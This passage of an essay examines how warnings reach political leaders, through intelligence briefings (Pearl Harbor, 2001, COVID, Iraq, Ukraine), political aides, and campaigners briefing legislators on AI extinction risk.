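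About six other officials read the brief under George H.W. Bush, and up to two dozen did under Bill Clinton. Beth Sanner, who briefed Trump in his first term, told The Cipher Brief that he didn't read it but took spoken briefings two or three times a week. She said she wasn't worried because several people in the West Wing read it every day and would have told him about anything urgent.

That safeguard depends on who those people are. AlterNet's *'Ongoing large distrust issues' fuel Trump move to limit access*, which summarises CNN reporting, reports that early in Trump's second term his aides cut the number of readers, partly because of earlier leaks, and that his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, at first decided who kept access. Trump sat through only 12 briefings in roughly his first hundred days back in office. Sanner thought that was too few, while the White House replied that his national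 security team kept him constantly informed. *Trump says he wants his new acting director of national intelligence to cut...* (Price and Kim, 2026) reported that Trump wanted Bill Pulte, the new acting director, to shrink the office that coordinates the brief.

### Talk and text

A written article gives every reader the same words and leaves a record that an inquiry can check, but readers need a person to answer their questions. On a Saturday in August 1991, George H.W. Bush reached the last item in his brief, a CIA judgement that a coup attempt in the Soviet Union was very likely. He asked Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, "Should I take this seriously?" Gates said yes and explained why. Soviet hardliners attempted a coup two days later.

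James Steinberg, Clinton's deputy national security adviser, thought about 75 per cent of the value of his intelligence briefings came from his relationship with the briefer. In 2007 George W. Bush's staff extended this personal contact to analysts through "deep dives", in which Bush read a paper the night before and then questioned the analyst who had written it. Fingar said the analysts could tell the president directly what they did not know and what they were assuming, which a one-page article tends to leave out.

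Briefing in conversation has drawbacks too. The briefer chooses which articles to raise, so some may never come up. Those present may remember the conversation differently. Someone who sees the president every day can also become part of the president's team. A senior CIA officer thought this had happened to George Tenet, the agency's director, who told Bush in December 2002 that the evidence of banned weapons in Iraq was "a slam dunk case".

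### Signals, noise and minorities

Japan surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 even though American codebreakers were reading its diplomatic messages. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who worked with the RAND Corporation, argued that the signals of an attack on Hawaii were mixed in with much more noise, her term for evidence that pointed elsewhere or nowhere. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where ships were berthed in Pearl Harbor. In hindsight, this looked like preparation for a bombing raid, but at the time Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, and much of the other evidence suggested an attack in South-East Asia. Intercepting more messages would have added noise as well as signals.

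The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. In his view, the worst errors usually came from the leaders who used intelligence, less often from analysts, and least often from the people who collected the raw information. He also thought every reform had a drawback. If analysts warn more readily, they raise more false alarms, and leaders stop listening. If a leader appoints someone to argue against the majority, colleagues soon discount the objections as part of the job.

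Cynthia Grabo, who specialised in warning at US intelligence agencies for about thirty years, put more of the blame on analysis. In *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a textbook she first wrote for intelligence officers in the early 1970s, she observed that in crises a minority had often reached the most nearly correct judgement. Bringing in more people tended to weaken the warning for the sake of agreement. The minority was usually scattered across the agencies, so a footnote recording one agency's dissent would not have shown its view.

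Grabo also found that the best warnings came from months of accumulated evidence rather than the latest reports. New indications sometimes stopped appearing ten days or two weeks before an attack, and readers of a daily publication could then think the danger was fading. An analyst who follows her method may therefore write an article that looks out of date beside the others in the President's Daily Brief.

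Grabo's point about minorities needs some care because she drew it from crises. If ten small groups of analysts each predict a different attack in one year, and one of those attacks comes, historians will find that a minority was right, although nine of the ten groups were wrong. She asked leaders only to give experienced dissenters a proper hearing, not to side with them.

Grabo wrote in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that the decision-maker "must know that he has been warned" and must trust the people warning him enough to act. A warning can therefore fail because it does not reach the leader, because the leader does not believe it, or because the leader believes it but still does too little.

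### Bin Laden, 2001

Between 20 January and 10 September 2001, the President's Daily Brief carried more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. If the brief appeared six days a week, that was about one such article for every five briefs, and about 3 per cent of all the articles George W. Bush received in it.

Five days after Bush took office, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, wrote to the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, that they "urgently" needed a review of al-Qaeda by the principals, the committee of cabinet-level officials (Elias, 2005, *Bush Administration's First Memo on al-Qaeda Declassified*). Clarke testified to the Commission that he was told his group should report to a committee of deputies instead (American Rhetoric, *Richard A. Clarke*). The principals did not meet on al-Qaeda until 4 September, more than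 seven months after his memo.

Under Clinton the same committee had moved much faster. In December 1999 the CIA warned that a plot foiled in Jordan was probably one of several, and the 9/11 Commission found that the principals met on the night of 8 December and told Clarke's group to draw up plans. The principals had a recent plot and a date, the millennium, to work with, while Clarke's memo of January 2001 gave them neither.

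On the day the principals finally met, Clarke sent Rice a note that asked, "Is al Qida a big deal?" In the note, quoted in the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight*, he urged officials to imagine a day when hundreds of Americans lay dead and to ask what they would wish they had done. The delay may have mattered less than the note suggests. The January proposals mostly concerned Afghanistan and al-Qaeda's operations abroad, and Clarke testified that adopting all of them immediately would not have prevented the attacks.

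The best-known article, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", appeared on 6 August. It was prompted by a question that Bush had asked, or that the briefer inferred from what he said, not by a new secret report. Of the 36 articles relating to bin Laden or al-Qaeda so far that year, it was the first devoted to a possible attack inside the United States. It reported that bin Laden had wanted to attack America since 1997, that al-Qaeda members had lived in the country for years, and that the FBI had seen suspicious activity consistent with preparations for hijackings and was running about 70 related investigations.

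The article gave no date, target or estimate of how likely an attack was, and did not suggest what the president might do. Treverton explains that the analysts meant to warn of a current danger, but the dry tone made the article read like history. Bush took it that way, and later said he already knew bin Laden "had designs on America" and had wanted to know whether something specific was about to happen.

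Bush also told the 9/11 Commission that he had found the 70 investigations heartening. The Commission later found that this figure was generous, because the FBI had counted each person under investigation separately and included fund-raising cases. In Britain in 2020, the health department's assurances similarly reassured ministers, who thought that somebody else was dealing with the problem.

Clarke received a different publication, the Senior Executive Intelligence Brief, which went to more people and contained less detail. The next day's edition kept the headline from the president's briefing but left out the suspected preparations for hijackings and the FBI investigations. Clarke, whose job was to coordinate the response, therefore learned less from his daily reading than the president did.

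Bush received the warning and believed that bin Laden wanted to attack, but he did not conclude that an attack at home might be close. The Commission found no sign that he and his top advisers discussed that possibility again before 11 September. Betts defended the administration in part, pointing out that in tense periods officials receive many inconclusive warnings with little guidance on which ones justify diverting resources. That would excuse a failure to guess the target, but asking the FBI what its 70 investigations had found would have taken very little effort.

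### The coronavirus in the brief, 2020

On 31 December 2019 an analyst at the National Center for Medical Intelligence, a small US Defense Department unit, logged a public notice of an unexplained pneumonia in China and considered issuing a pandemic warning. On 24 January the centre put the chance of a global pandemic within four months at "roughly even", which means 45 to 55 per cent on the US intelligence scale. Five days later Whitty gave British ministers his figure of 10 per cent, which applied only to the worst case.

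The Washington Post reported that the President's Daily Brief had carried warnings about the coronavirus more than a dozen times in January and February, in full articles and shorter updates. The story relied on unnamed officials and also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Trump's intelligence briefing book repeatedly cited coronavirus threat*. An official in the intelligence director's office said "the detail of this is not true" but would not elaborate. CNN's *Trump downplayed coronavirus despite more than a dozen warnings in daily briefings* reported that the acting director, Richard Grenell, wrote "This isn't true". It also quoted a source who dated the brief's first mention of the virus to 3 January.

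A White House official gave a different count in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump had two intelligence briefings on coronavirus in late January*, saying that intelligence officers briefed Trump on the virus only twice in January, on the 23rd and 28th. The two counts are compatible because one covers written items and the other covers conversations. Trump routinely skipped the written brief, so he could have heard only a few of the many warnings sent to him.

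On 23 January, according to the official, the briefers told Trump that the virus was poised to spread around the world but would not be deadly for most people who caught it. Both statements were true, but the second is true of nearly every pandemic, and it probably made the briefing more reassuring than alarming. If half of 330 million Americans caught a virus that killed 1 per cent of those infected, 1.65 million people would die, even though 99 in every 100 infected people would survive. Trump said later that the briefers had spoken "very matter-of-factly".

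Accounts of the 28 January meeting differ. The White House official said Trump heard that the virus had left China, that all the deaths so far had been inside China, and that Beijing was withholding data. In his book *Rage*, the journalist Bob Woodward wrote that Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, told Trump the virus would be the biggest national security threat of his presidency. A witness told congressional investigators that O'Brien's deputy, Matthew Pottinger, was "losing it" as he tried to convince the president. All three accounts may be accurate, because the first covers what the intelligence officers reported and the others cover how Trump's advisers interpreted it. If so, the alarm came from the advisers rather than the intelligence briefing.

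The fullest reconstruction comes from Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee, whose chairman, Adam Schiff, had led the prosecution at Trump's first impeachment trial. CNN's *US intel agencies likely missed chances to investigate Covid pandemic's origin* (2022) explains that the executive branch refused to give them the articles, so they worked from drafts and interviews. They found that one agency had helped to write an early February article concluding that containment was unlikely. They also criticised the agencies for being slow to direct secret sources at the outbreak. In January the agencies wrote mostly from public and diplomatic reports, so their articles would have given the president little more than the newspapers did.

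By 7 February Trump seems to have believed at least part of the warning. He told Woodward in a recorded interview that the virus spread through the air and was "more deadly than even your strenuous flus", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump knew coronavirus was 'deadly' and worse than flu* (2020). Later that month he told the public that cases would soon be close to zero, and in March he told Woodward that he had wanted to play the danger down.

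Trump restricted travel from China on 31 January, but in February his administration did not secure enough protective equipment or develop a working test. Pottinger pressed that month for a halt to flights from Europe, which Trump ordered in mid-March. Not all of Trump's advisers agreed with Pottinger. On 27 February the health secretary, Alex Azar, was still telling Congress that the risk to the public was low, although some health officials were giving much blunter warnings in private memos and in public.

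### The Iraq dossier, 2002

In 2002 British leaders left out the doubts in the intelligence they had received when they warned the public about Iraq's weapons. On 24 September Tony Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, based on papers by the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior officials who agree assessments for ministers. The committee had called the intelligence "sporadic and patchy" in March, and on 9 September it wrote that intelligence "remains limited". Blair wrote in the dossier's foreword that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein had continued to produce chemical and biological weapons, and he told the House of Commons that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

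The most famous claim in the dossier was that Iraq could use such weapons within 45 minutes of an order. It came from a report that munitions could be with military units and ready to fire in 20 to 45 minutes. Analysts thought this probably meant short-range battlefield weapons, but the committee didn't make that clear in its own paper or in the dossier. The draft's wording was that Iraq "may be able" to do this. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications director, remarked that "may" was weaker than the summary's wording, and the committee's chairman, John Scarlett, replied that he had tightened the language. On the day of publication, London's *Evening Standard* ran the headline "45 minutes from attack".

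Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, objected to another statement in the draft, that Saddam was prepared to use these weapons "if he believes his regime is under threat". Powell saw that readers could conclude that Saddam would be dangerous only if attacked. Scarlett removed the condition, which turned a judgement about how Iraq would respond to an invasion into a reason to consider invading.

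Brian Jones, who ran the defence intelligence branch that studied chemical and biological weapons, thought the draft too certain and put his reservations in writing. His superiors overruled him and his colleagues, telling him that a further report, too secret for his branch to see, dealt with his concerns. The Secret Intelligence Service withdrew that report the following year. Jones and his colleagues were the kind of minority that Grabo had described.

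Lord Butler, the former cabinet secretary, reviewed the affair in 2004, after inspectors in occupied Iraq had failed to find stockpiles. He found no deliberate distortion, and concluded that the dossier went to the outer limits of the intelligence but not beyond them. However, the dossier did not make the committee's warnings about the limitations of the intelligence clear enough, which he called a serious weakness because readers may have thought the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was. He also recommended that the committee's chairman be someone "demonstrably beyond influence", and so probably in their last post before retirement.

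The committee had told Blair its doubts, and he seems to have believed in the threat despite them. Members of Parliament did not have those doubts before them when they voted for war in March 2003. Officials who lean towards what a superior expects, as NASA's managers may have done, will make a warning stronger when that superior is building a case.

### Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

In October 2021 intelligence chiefs told President Joe Biden that Vladimir Putin was preparing a large-scale invasion of Ukraine. Biden sent the CIA's director, William Burns, to Moscow in early November to say that the United States knew of the plan. Later that month Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO allies. Some European governments were wary when Washington began to warn them about Russia, because they remembered Iraq.

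Officials then declassified far more than usual, including an estimate that Russia might use up to 175,000 troops and a claim that it planned to stage a video as a pretext. On 18 February 2022 Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade. Russia attacked on 24 February.

All the main allies had received the warning, and newspapers had published satellite photographs of the troops. Britain believed it and began flying anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in January. The French and German governments were much more doubtful. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* afterwards that the Americans had been right. He said French intelligence had thought that conquering Ukraine would have "a monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to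 leave by road.

Burkhard's explanation suggests that the French did not dispute the number of tanks, but inferred that Putin would not invade because an invasion would be a mistake, which it arguably was. Grabo had warned that judging an adversary's intentions depends on understanding its goals and its willingness to take risks, and that a nation puts itself in danger if it discounts a massive and sudden military build-up.

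Officials in Berlin who looked outside government for a second opinion would have found little to change their minds. In *Caught off Guard?* (2024), Eva Michaels studied how experts in Germany had warned about the war. She found that many recognised the danger was growing but few warned plainly of a full-scale invasion.

The Americans correctly warned that Russia would attack Ukraine, but many of their officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. That forecast gave allies who believed the warning a reason to hesitate over sending heavy weapons that Russia might capture.

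Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, asked Western leaders in late January not to spread panic. He told *The Washington Post* in August that if he had prepared the public for war the previous autumn, the country would have lost $7 billion a month and Russia would have taken it in three days. Whatever he privately believed, the warning meant he had to choose between protecting the economy and preparing the public. His armed forces prepared more quietly. Shortly before the attack, they moved many of their aircraft and air-defence units, which helped those units survive the first strikes.

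## Warning through political aides and legislative staff

Chief scientific advisers and intelligence briefers are supposed to tell leaders about dangers, while political aides are supposed to help one politician succeed. Aides will spend time on a warning if they think it matters to that politician. They also decide much of what the politician reads and whom the politician meets, and an outside expert often has no other way to reach the politician.

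### What aides control

Aides control leaders' diaries, so a chief of staff can prevent a meeting without refusing it, for example by giving a dam engineer fifteen minutes on a Friday afternoon after a call that always overruns. What aides know about a visitor also affects access. For a 2015 paper, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members. Offices that knew the visitors had donated to campaigns made senior people available three to four times as often as the others.

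Aides also control the papers before and after a meeting. In Britain a private secretary usually sits in on the minister's meetings and writes the note telling the department what the minister decided. If the note records that the minister is content with current plans for the dam, officials will act on it, whatever the minister told the engineer. Special advisers, whom ministers appoint to give political advice, may comment on civil servants' papers. Their code of conduct forbids them to suppress or replace those papers, but a covering comment such as "one for after the election" can have nearly the same effect.

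Aides also have a large say in who attends meetings. Pfiffner (2008), in *Policy Making in the Bush White House*, examined four important decisions that George W. Bush made without broad deliberation among his staff or Cabinet. On 13 November 2001, for example, Bush signed an order creating military commissions to try foreign terrorism suspects. Vice President Dick Cheney's office had led the drafting. Neither Condoleezza Rice nor Colin Powell, the secretary of state, knew that Bush was about to sign the order, so Powell had no chance to object.

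An aide's least visible power is choosing which options go into a decision memo. Suppose the aide drafting the memo about the dam lists three: move 9,000 people out of the valley permanently, do nothing, or commission a study next year. Few ministers would pick either extreme, so the aide has in effect chosen the study. The engineer wanted to lower the reservoir by four metres before the winter, but the memo leaves that out, so the minister will never know it was possible.

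Aides also judge whether a question needs the leader's attention. Keith Hennessey, who directed the National Economic Council under George W. Bush, told the Bush Center that a president spends his time on the "really nasty choices" that nobody else can or will make. He said many of these are trade-offs between values, such as security and privacy, rather than engineering problems. A warning about a spillway looks like an engineering problem, so a sensible aide will send it back to a department. The engineer has a better chance of reaching the leader by presenting a choice that only the leader can make, such as whether to cut the region's electricity supply this winter to protect the town.

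### Multiple advocacy

Alexander George, a political scientist at Stanford University, thought presidents could benefit from the rivalry among their advisers. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) proposed structured debates in front of the leader between advocates from different parts of the government or from outside it. He did not trust rivalry alone to produce a fair debate, so he gave the leader three tasks.

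The leader must make sure that somebody argues for each serious option, and must make up for differences in the advocates' resources, including staff, information, skill in argument and access to the leader. If a minister invites an energy department with forty economists and a dam inspectorate with one engineer, the debate is unbalanced, and the minister might need to lend the engineer some analysts. The leader must also look for faults in the process and correct them before they affect the decision. George's examples include an unpopular option that nobody will defend and a plan whose assumptions only its supporters have checked.

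George wanted a senior aide, such as the national security adviser, to act as custodian of this process. The custodian would bring in missing views and keep the debate fair, which is hard for anyone who is also pushing a policy. McGeorge Bundy, Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser, came to relay other people's views less and argue for his own more, particularly for escalation in Vietnam.

The White House can bring up options that no department would raise. George cites a study crediting the Nixon White House's formal system of policy reviews with an important part in the president's decision to renounce biological weapons. Only the Army really wanted the weapons, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialised in them. But the question had never reached the president, because proposing a change would have caused conflict between departments and the heads of Defense and State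 both held back. Many warnings about rare dangers face the same obstacle, since a department would have to quarrel with another to raise them.

Debate cannot make up for missing analysis, however. In 1954 Dwight Eisenhower's advisers debated whether to intervene in support of the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam, and he decided against it. George thought multiple advocacy had been unusually vigorous and effective in this case. Yet he conceded that only General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, had an adequate analytical basis for what he said, and Ridgway's study came late.

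Destler (1972), in *Multiple Advocacy*, a comment published alongside George's article, objected that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but had paid little attention to how the custodian would get the power to play it. Destler also quoted Theodore Sorensen, an aide to John F. Kennedy, who observed that a president choosing between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers. Presidents therefore hesitate to overrule a Cabinet member whose prestige is at stake, and pay more attention to the person who will carry out the decision than to a mere "kibitzer", or onlooker, which an outside scientist nearly always is.

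Insiders can also be punished for dissent. According to a former official quoted by George, Johnson's White House shut Vice President Hubert Humphrey out of its inner councils for some months after he opposed the bombing of North Vietnam in February 1965. George also accepted that crises strain multiple advocacy just when a leader most needs it. Thirty years after he proposed it, George and Stern (2002) reviewed the subsequent research in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* and concluded that practices of this kind had improved decisions and exposed avoidable errors. They added that the practices were hard to evaluate because presidents had applied them unevenly. George was judging his own proposal, but the finding is modest enough to be believable.

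### The leader's own experience

Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, thought Alexander George's balanced debate unrealistic because he had not allowed for the politics around advisers. She asked how a leader's foreign policy experience changes what advisers do, and compared the Iraq wars of 1991 and 2003. Many of the same officials served in both, but George H.W. Bush had been an ambassador, an envoy to China, director of the CIA and vice president, while George W. Bush had almost no foreign policy experience.

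Saunders argues that an experienced leader asks better questions, and that advisers who expect good questions check their work more carefully. Briefing does not make up for inexperience, because a person needs background knowledge to use new facts and to notice what is missing. In early March 2003, George W. Bush asked his top commander, General Tommy Franks, about plans for Iraq after the invasion. Franks said there would be "lord mayors" in the major cities and towns. Bush seemed satisfied and hardly followed up.

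Strong advisers also have more freedom under an inexperienced leader, since they can expect little challenge. Cheney and Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, gained most from this. Powell had the standing to argue against them, but Saunders writes that the administration marginalised him almost from the start, partly because he threatened to overshadow the president. She also expects advisers to give inexperienced leaders proposals that look more certain than they are, because such leaders probably dislike ambiguity more.

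Saunders compares only two wars, twelve years apart, which cannot prove a general rule. She acknowledges that the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the decay of Iraq between the wars make the comparison imperfect. She also stresses that expertise hardly transfers from one subject to another, so a president who spent thirty years in diplomacy is a novice on reactor design or machine learning. Nearly every leader who receives a technical warning is therefore as inexperienced in its subject as the younger Bush was in foreign policy, and needs at least one person in the room who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

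### How well aides know the voters

Legislators depend on aides too, and those aides judge a warning partly by whether voters would care about it. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, tested how well senior aides know what voters think. In August 2016 they wrote to the chief of staff and legislative director, or the nearest equivalent, in every office in Congress. These aides combine letters, lobbying and research into a recommendation on how to vote. The 101 who replied came from 91 offices, a response rate of 9.6 per cent.

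The aides estimated what percentage of people in their member's district or state supported each of five policies, and the researchers compared the answers with estimates from large public surveys. Ninety-one per cent of aides underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 per cent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health reform, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated it.

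Long service in Congress did not make aides more accurate, and close elections made little difference. Even Republican aides who expected their member to win by only two points were off by an estimated 43 points on gun checks. The aides' own opinions mattered more. Estimates from aides who favoured a policy differed from those of aides who opposed it by 17 to 36 points, depending on the policy.

Aides' accuracy also seemed to depend on whom they listened to. Over 80 per cent said constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to their advice. But aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and citizens' groups made larger errors, as did those whose members got more of their campaign money from the industries concerned. The researchers could not separate the effect of business groups from that of conservative ones, because nearly all the business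 groups in the survey took conservative positions.

In one of two experiments, half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people and said how many had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus "a group that provided campaign contributions to my Member". The average count was 2.84 for the first list and 3.30 for the second, which suggests that about 45 per cent of aides had gained a new perspective from a donor group. The sample was so small that the true figure could be almost none or almost all. The question also doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind, because an aide who learned something from a donor might have learned it anyway.

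In the other experiment, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill. Sixty-two per cent thought letters from employees of a large local company would be very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34 per cent for letters from ordinary constituents and 29 per cent for letters from members of a non-profit citizens' group. Each version went to between 17 and 36 aides, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap between the employees' letters and the other two kinds was too large to be easily explained by chance.

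The survey covered well-known party disputes, so it does not show how aides would judge opinion about a solar storm. It does suggest that an aide who says "nobody in our district cares about this" may be wrong by a wide margin, and that a local poll is worth bringing to the meeting. Aides may also discount letters from a campaign organised by a scientists' association as the work of a pressure group, whereas a letter from staff at the district's main hospital might count for more. Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found in *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* that offices also contact interested groups to ask for their views, so an expert can try to become someone the office calls.

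### Briefing British parliamentarians on AI

ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It began briefing British parliamentarians in 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Between September 2024 and February 2026 it held 140 first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with staff alone. García Martínez, who led the work, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 42 per cent were with members of the House of Commons, 35 per cent with members of the House of Lords, and 22 per cent with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

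The group asked parliamentarians to sign a statement. It begins with the fact that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and ends with a call for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staff and members who saw an early version all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes believed them but kept the word because leading experts used it to describe the danger. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

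People who deal with parliamentarians every day had predicted that nobody would sign. A few signatures are enough to refute that, so the prediction was clearly wrong despite the weaknesses in the rest of the evidence. Many advisers would have softened the wording after hearing this prediction, and would never have learned that the change was unnecessary.

How much the briefings persuaded people is much less certain. García Martínez is an advocate describing her own campaign, and people who agree to a 45-minute meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. Dividing the 100 signatures by the 126 briefings doesn't give a success rate either, because colleagues and constituents also brought in supporters, some of whom ControlAI may never have briefed. An earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez,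 2025), gives a better figure. It reports that one in three of the lawmakers the group had met by mid-May 2025 signed.

Nobody knows how many lawmakers would have signed without a briefing, or how many more would have signed a statement about "severe harm". The subject was becoming more prominent, partly because of sexualised deepfake images, so some would have signed anyway. ControlAI could test its wording by sending different versions to randomly chosen offices, as Kalla and Broockman did to test the effect of donations.

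Signing a statement is also easier than passing a law. The four legislatures have roughly 1,700 members between them, so 100 signers are about 6 per cent, and most of those signers have no power over government policy. The statement gives no probability, so one signer may think the chance of extinction is one in ten and another one in a million. Some supporters have gone further and used debates and newspaper articles to call for a prohibition. In January 2026 members of the House of Lords repeatedly asked ministers whether the government would consider one, though ministers can answer such questions without changing anything.

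ControlAI's method responds to the problem that politicians judge the messenger when they cannot judge the evidence. García Martínez found that when she said "AI poses an extinction risk", politicians asked "How so?", and someone from a small campaign group had little authority to answer. Showing them the names of the scientists and company heads who had signed a 2023 statement worked better. When some parliamentarians suspected that the company heads were talking up their products, she pointed to scientists with no such interest and to employees who had been willing to give up valuable shares to speak out.

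Other doubts came from parliamentarians' unstated assumptions. One told her that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk, because "that is what boards are for". Ministers in early 2020 had similar faith in the health department. An adviser who asks why a politician is unworried may find that the politician accepts the danger but thinks somebody else is handling it.

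### Congress in 2023 and 2026

In May and June 2023 a researcher from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, held between 50 and 70 meetings with congressional aides. The researcher, writing as Orpheus in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, expected scepticism but found curiosity. ChatGPT was about six months old, and aides with many other priorities wanted someone to explain what a language model was. Most of them were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, who rank below the chief of staff and legislative director. Few offices planned to do anything, although about one in ten was considering introducing or helping to lead legislation.

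Many aides accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe and were glad that somebody else was working on it. Orpheus met about four who cared a great deal about the risk of extinction and were well placed to help with a bill. Orpheus thought most of the trip's value lay in finding them. Only two members of Congress met Orpheus through these contacts, which is few if the aim was to reach legislators. But the aides who kept sending questions or draft proposals afterwards may have been more useful than a short meeting with their employer.

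Orpheus also softened the message in advance by listing loss of control over AI systems among other dangers and rarely making it the main point. Orpheus later wished to have emphasised it more. ControlAI kept its most alarming word and gained signatures, but the two cases differ in country, year, audience and request, so they can't show that bluntness works better. They do show that aides and advocates can be too timid when they guess how an audience will react.

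By 2026 aides in Congress had a different problem, because members wanted to act on AI but gave them no further direction. *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who says aides tell him "my boss wants to do something on AI". Members had nearly 270 pages of draft legislation to consider. AI companies offered them briefings, and Meta alone had spent $26 million on lobbying the year before.

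Members were already alarmed about AI. At a House subcommittee's round table in April 2026, Representative Eli Crane, a Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction", according to the news report *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible limits in place. Members needed someone without a commercial interest to compare their options, since another warning that AI is dangerous would have told them little.

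Congress used to have its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. In 23 years the office wrote some 750 reports on technical subjects under a board with equal numbers from each party. Congress abolished it in the 1990s as part of a drive for smaller government. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called it "better than nothing". Technical fellows also work in members' offices, though critics say that too many fellowships have links with industry.

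### Planning an approach

Whether an expert should start with the politician or an aide depends mostly on how many aides there are. A member of the House of Representatives may employ up to 18 full-time staff, and the senior ones write the advice on how to vote. García Martínez found that British MPs typically have three to five, many of them busy with constituents' problems, while members of the House of Lords often have fewer and some have none. It therefore makes sense to start with the aide who covers the subject in Washington, but to ask for the member in Westminster. García Martínez still valued meetings with staff for trying out new arguments, because staff ask more questions and more readily admit what they do not understand.

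Experts who want to reach the top of government can seldom avoid the aides, who control the diary. They should find out which aide has to write the memo, and write a page that this person could use almost unchanged. Orpheus sent the aides a paper of more than 20 pages after the meetings and later wished it had been much shorter. Halfway through the trip, Orpheus began bringing a single printed page and regretted not doing so from the start. A 45-minute briefing suits a backbencher, but a prime minister's private secretary may have only five minutes. García Martínez advises against filling even the longer meeting with technical detail, because politicians will not speak publicly about something they cannot explain in their own words.

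A warning should also come with a request. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through an explanation to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" Congressional aides often asked Orpheus for draft legislation and seemed to take people more seriously if they had it. A scientist who brings a bill has become an issue advocate, in Pielke's terms, and may lose the trust of those who oppose it. A smaller request avoids most of that risk. The dam engineer could ask the aide to have the minister ask the energy department one question, such as how far the reservoir would have to fall to make the spillway safe, and set a date for the answer. An opponent of new spending could agree to that, and the department would have to work out the option that the aide's memo had left out.

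Offices are overloaded, and a message that gets no reply has often just arrived on a bad day, so it is worth following up. García Martínez wrote to people repeatedly, and says that nobody was angry and some thanked her. A reminder is more useful if it contains something new, such as a test result or the date of the next inspection. It also helps to know more than one person in the office. The senior aides in the congressional survey had worked for their member for about five years on average, so a warning about a once-in-a-century flood will still be relevant after nearly everyone who heard it has left.

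## Going around a blocked channel

An expert who sends a clear warning, follows it up and still hears nothing useful should find out whether the channel is blocked or only slow before going over anyone's head. Bypassing people has serious drawbacks and is sometimes unfair to them.

The clearest sign of a blockage is that nobody acknowledges the warning, although one unanswered letter proves little. Suppose a dam engineer writes to a minister's office and at first thinks it is equally likely to be working or blocked. If a working office ignores half its letters from strangers and a blocked one ignores all of them, the chance of a blockage is two in three after one unanswered letter and eight in nine after three.

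Another sign of a blocked channel is a reply that names no one. "Officials are considering the matter" may be true, but the engineer should ask which official will decide and when. If the office cannot answer, it has probably filed the letter without acting on it.

It can be hard to tell whether repeated requests for further study mean a channel is blocked, because more study is sometimes the right response. An official who really needs a second flood model can say what result would lead to lowering the reservoir. If no result would, the study only delays the decision, and a dam with a 1 per cent yearly chance of failure has that chance of failing in each year of delay.

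The leader may also have received the warning and decided not to act. In that case, a new messenger will not help much, and the engineer would do better to bring new evidence or a cheaper option.

### Dissent on the record

The easiest way around a superior is to write down the disagreement and make sure it enters the official file. Brian Jones did this over the Iraq dossier in 2002. His objections did not change the dossier, but the Butler review could draw on them two years later.

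Some organisations require someone to answer a warning. Since 1971 American diplomats have been able to send objections through the State Department's Dissent Channel to the Policy Planning Staff, which must reply. In July 2021, 23 diplomats in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could fall soon after American troops left at the end of August. Their cable reached Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, within days, and he read and answered it. The Taliban took Kabul only about a month later, on 15 August.

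### Einstein's letter and the uranium committee

A trusted outsider can take a warning directly to a leader, bypassing the leader's staff. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. By the summer of 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, feared that Germany would build a uranium bomb. Szilard had no standing in Washington, so he asked Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt. A fellow refugee introduced Szilard to Alexander Sachs, an economist at the Lehman Corporation who had worked on Roosevelt's 1932 campaign and could get an appointment with him.

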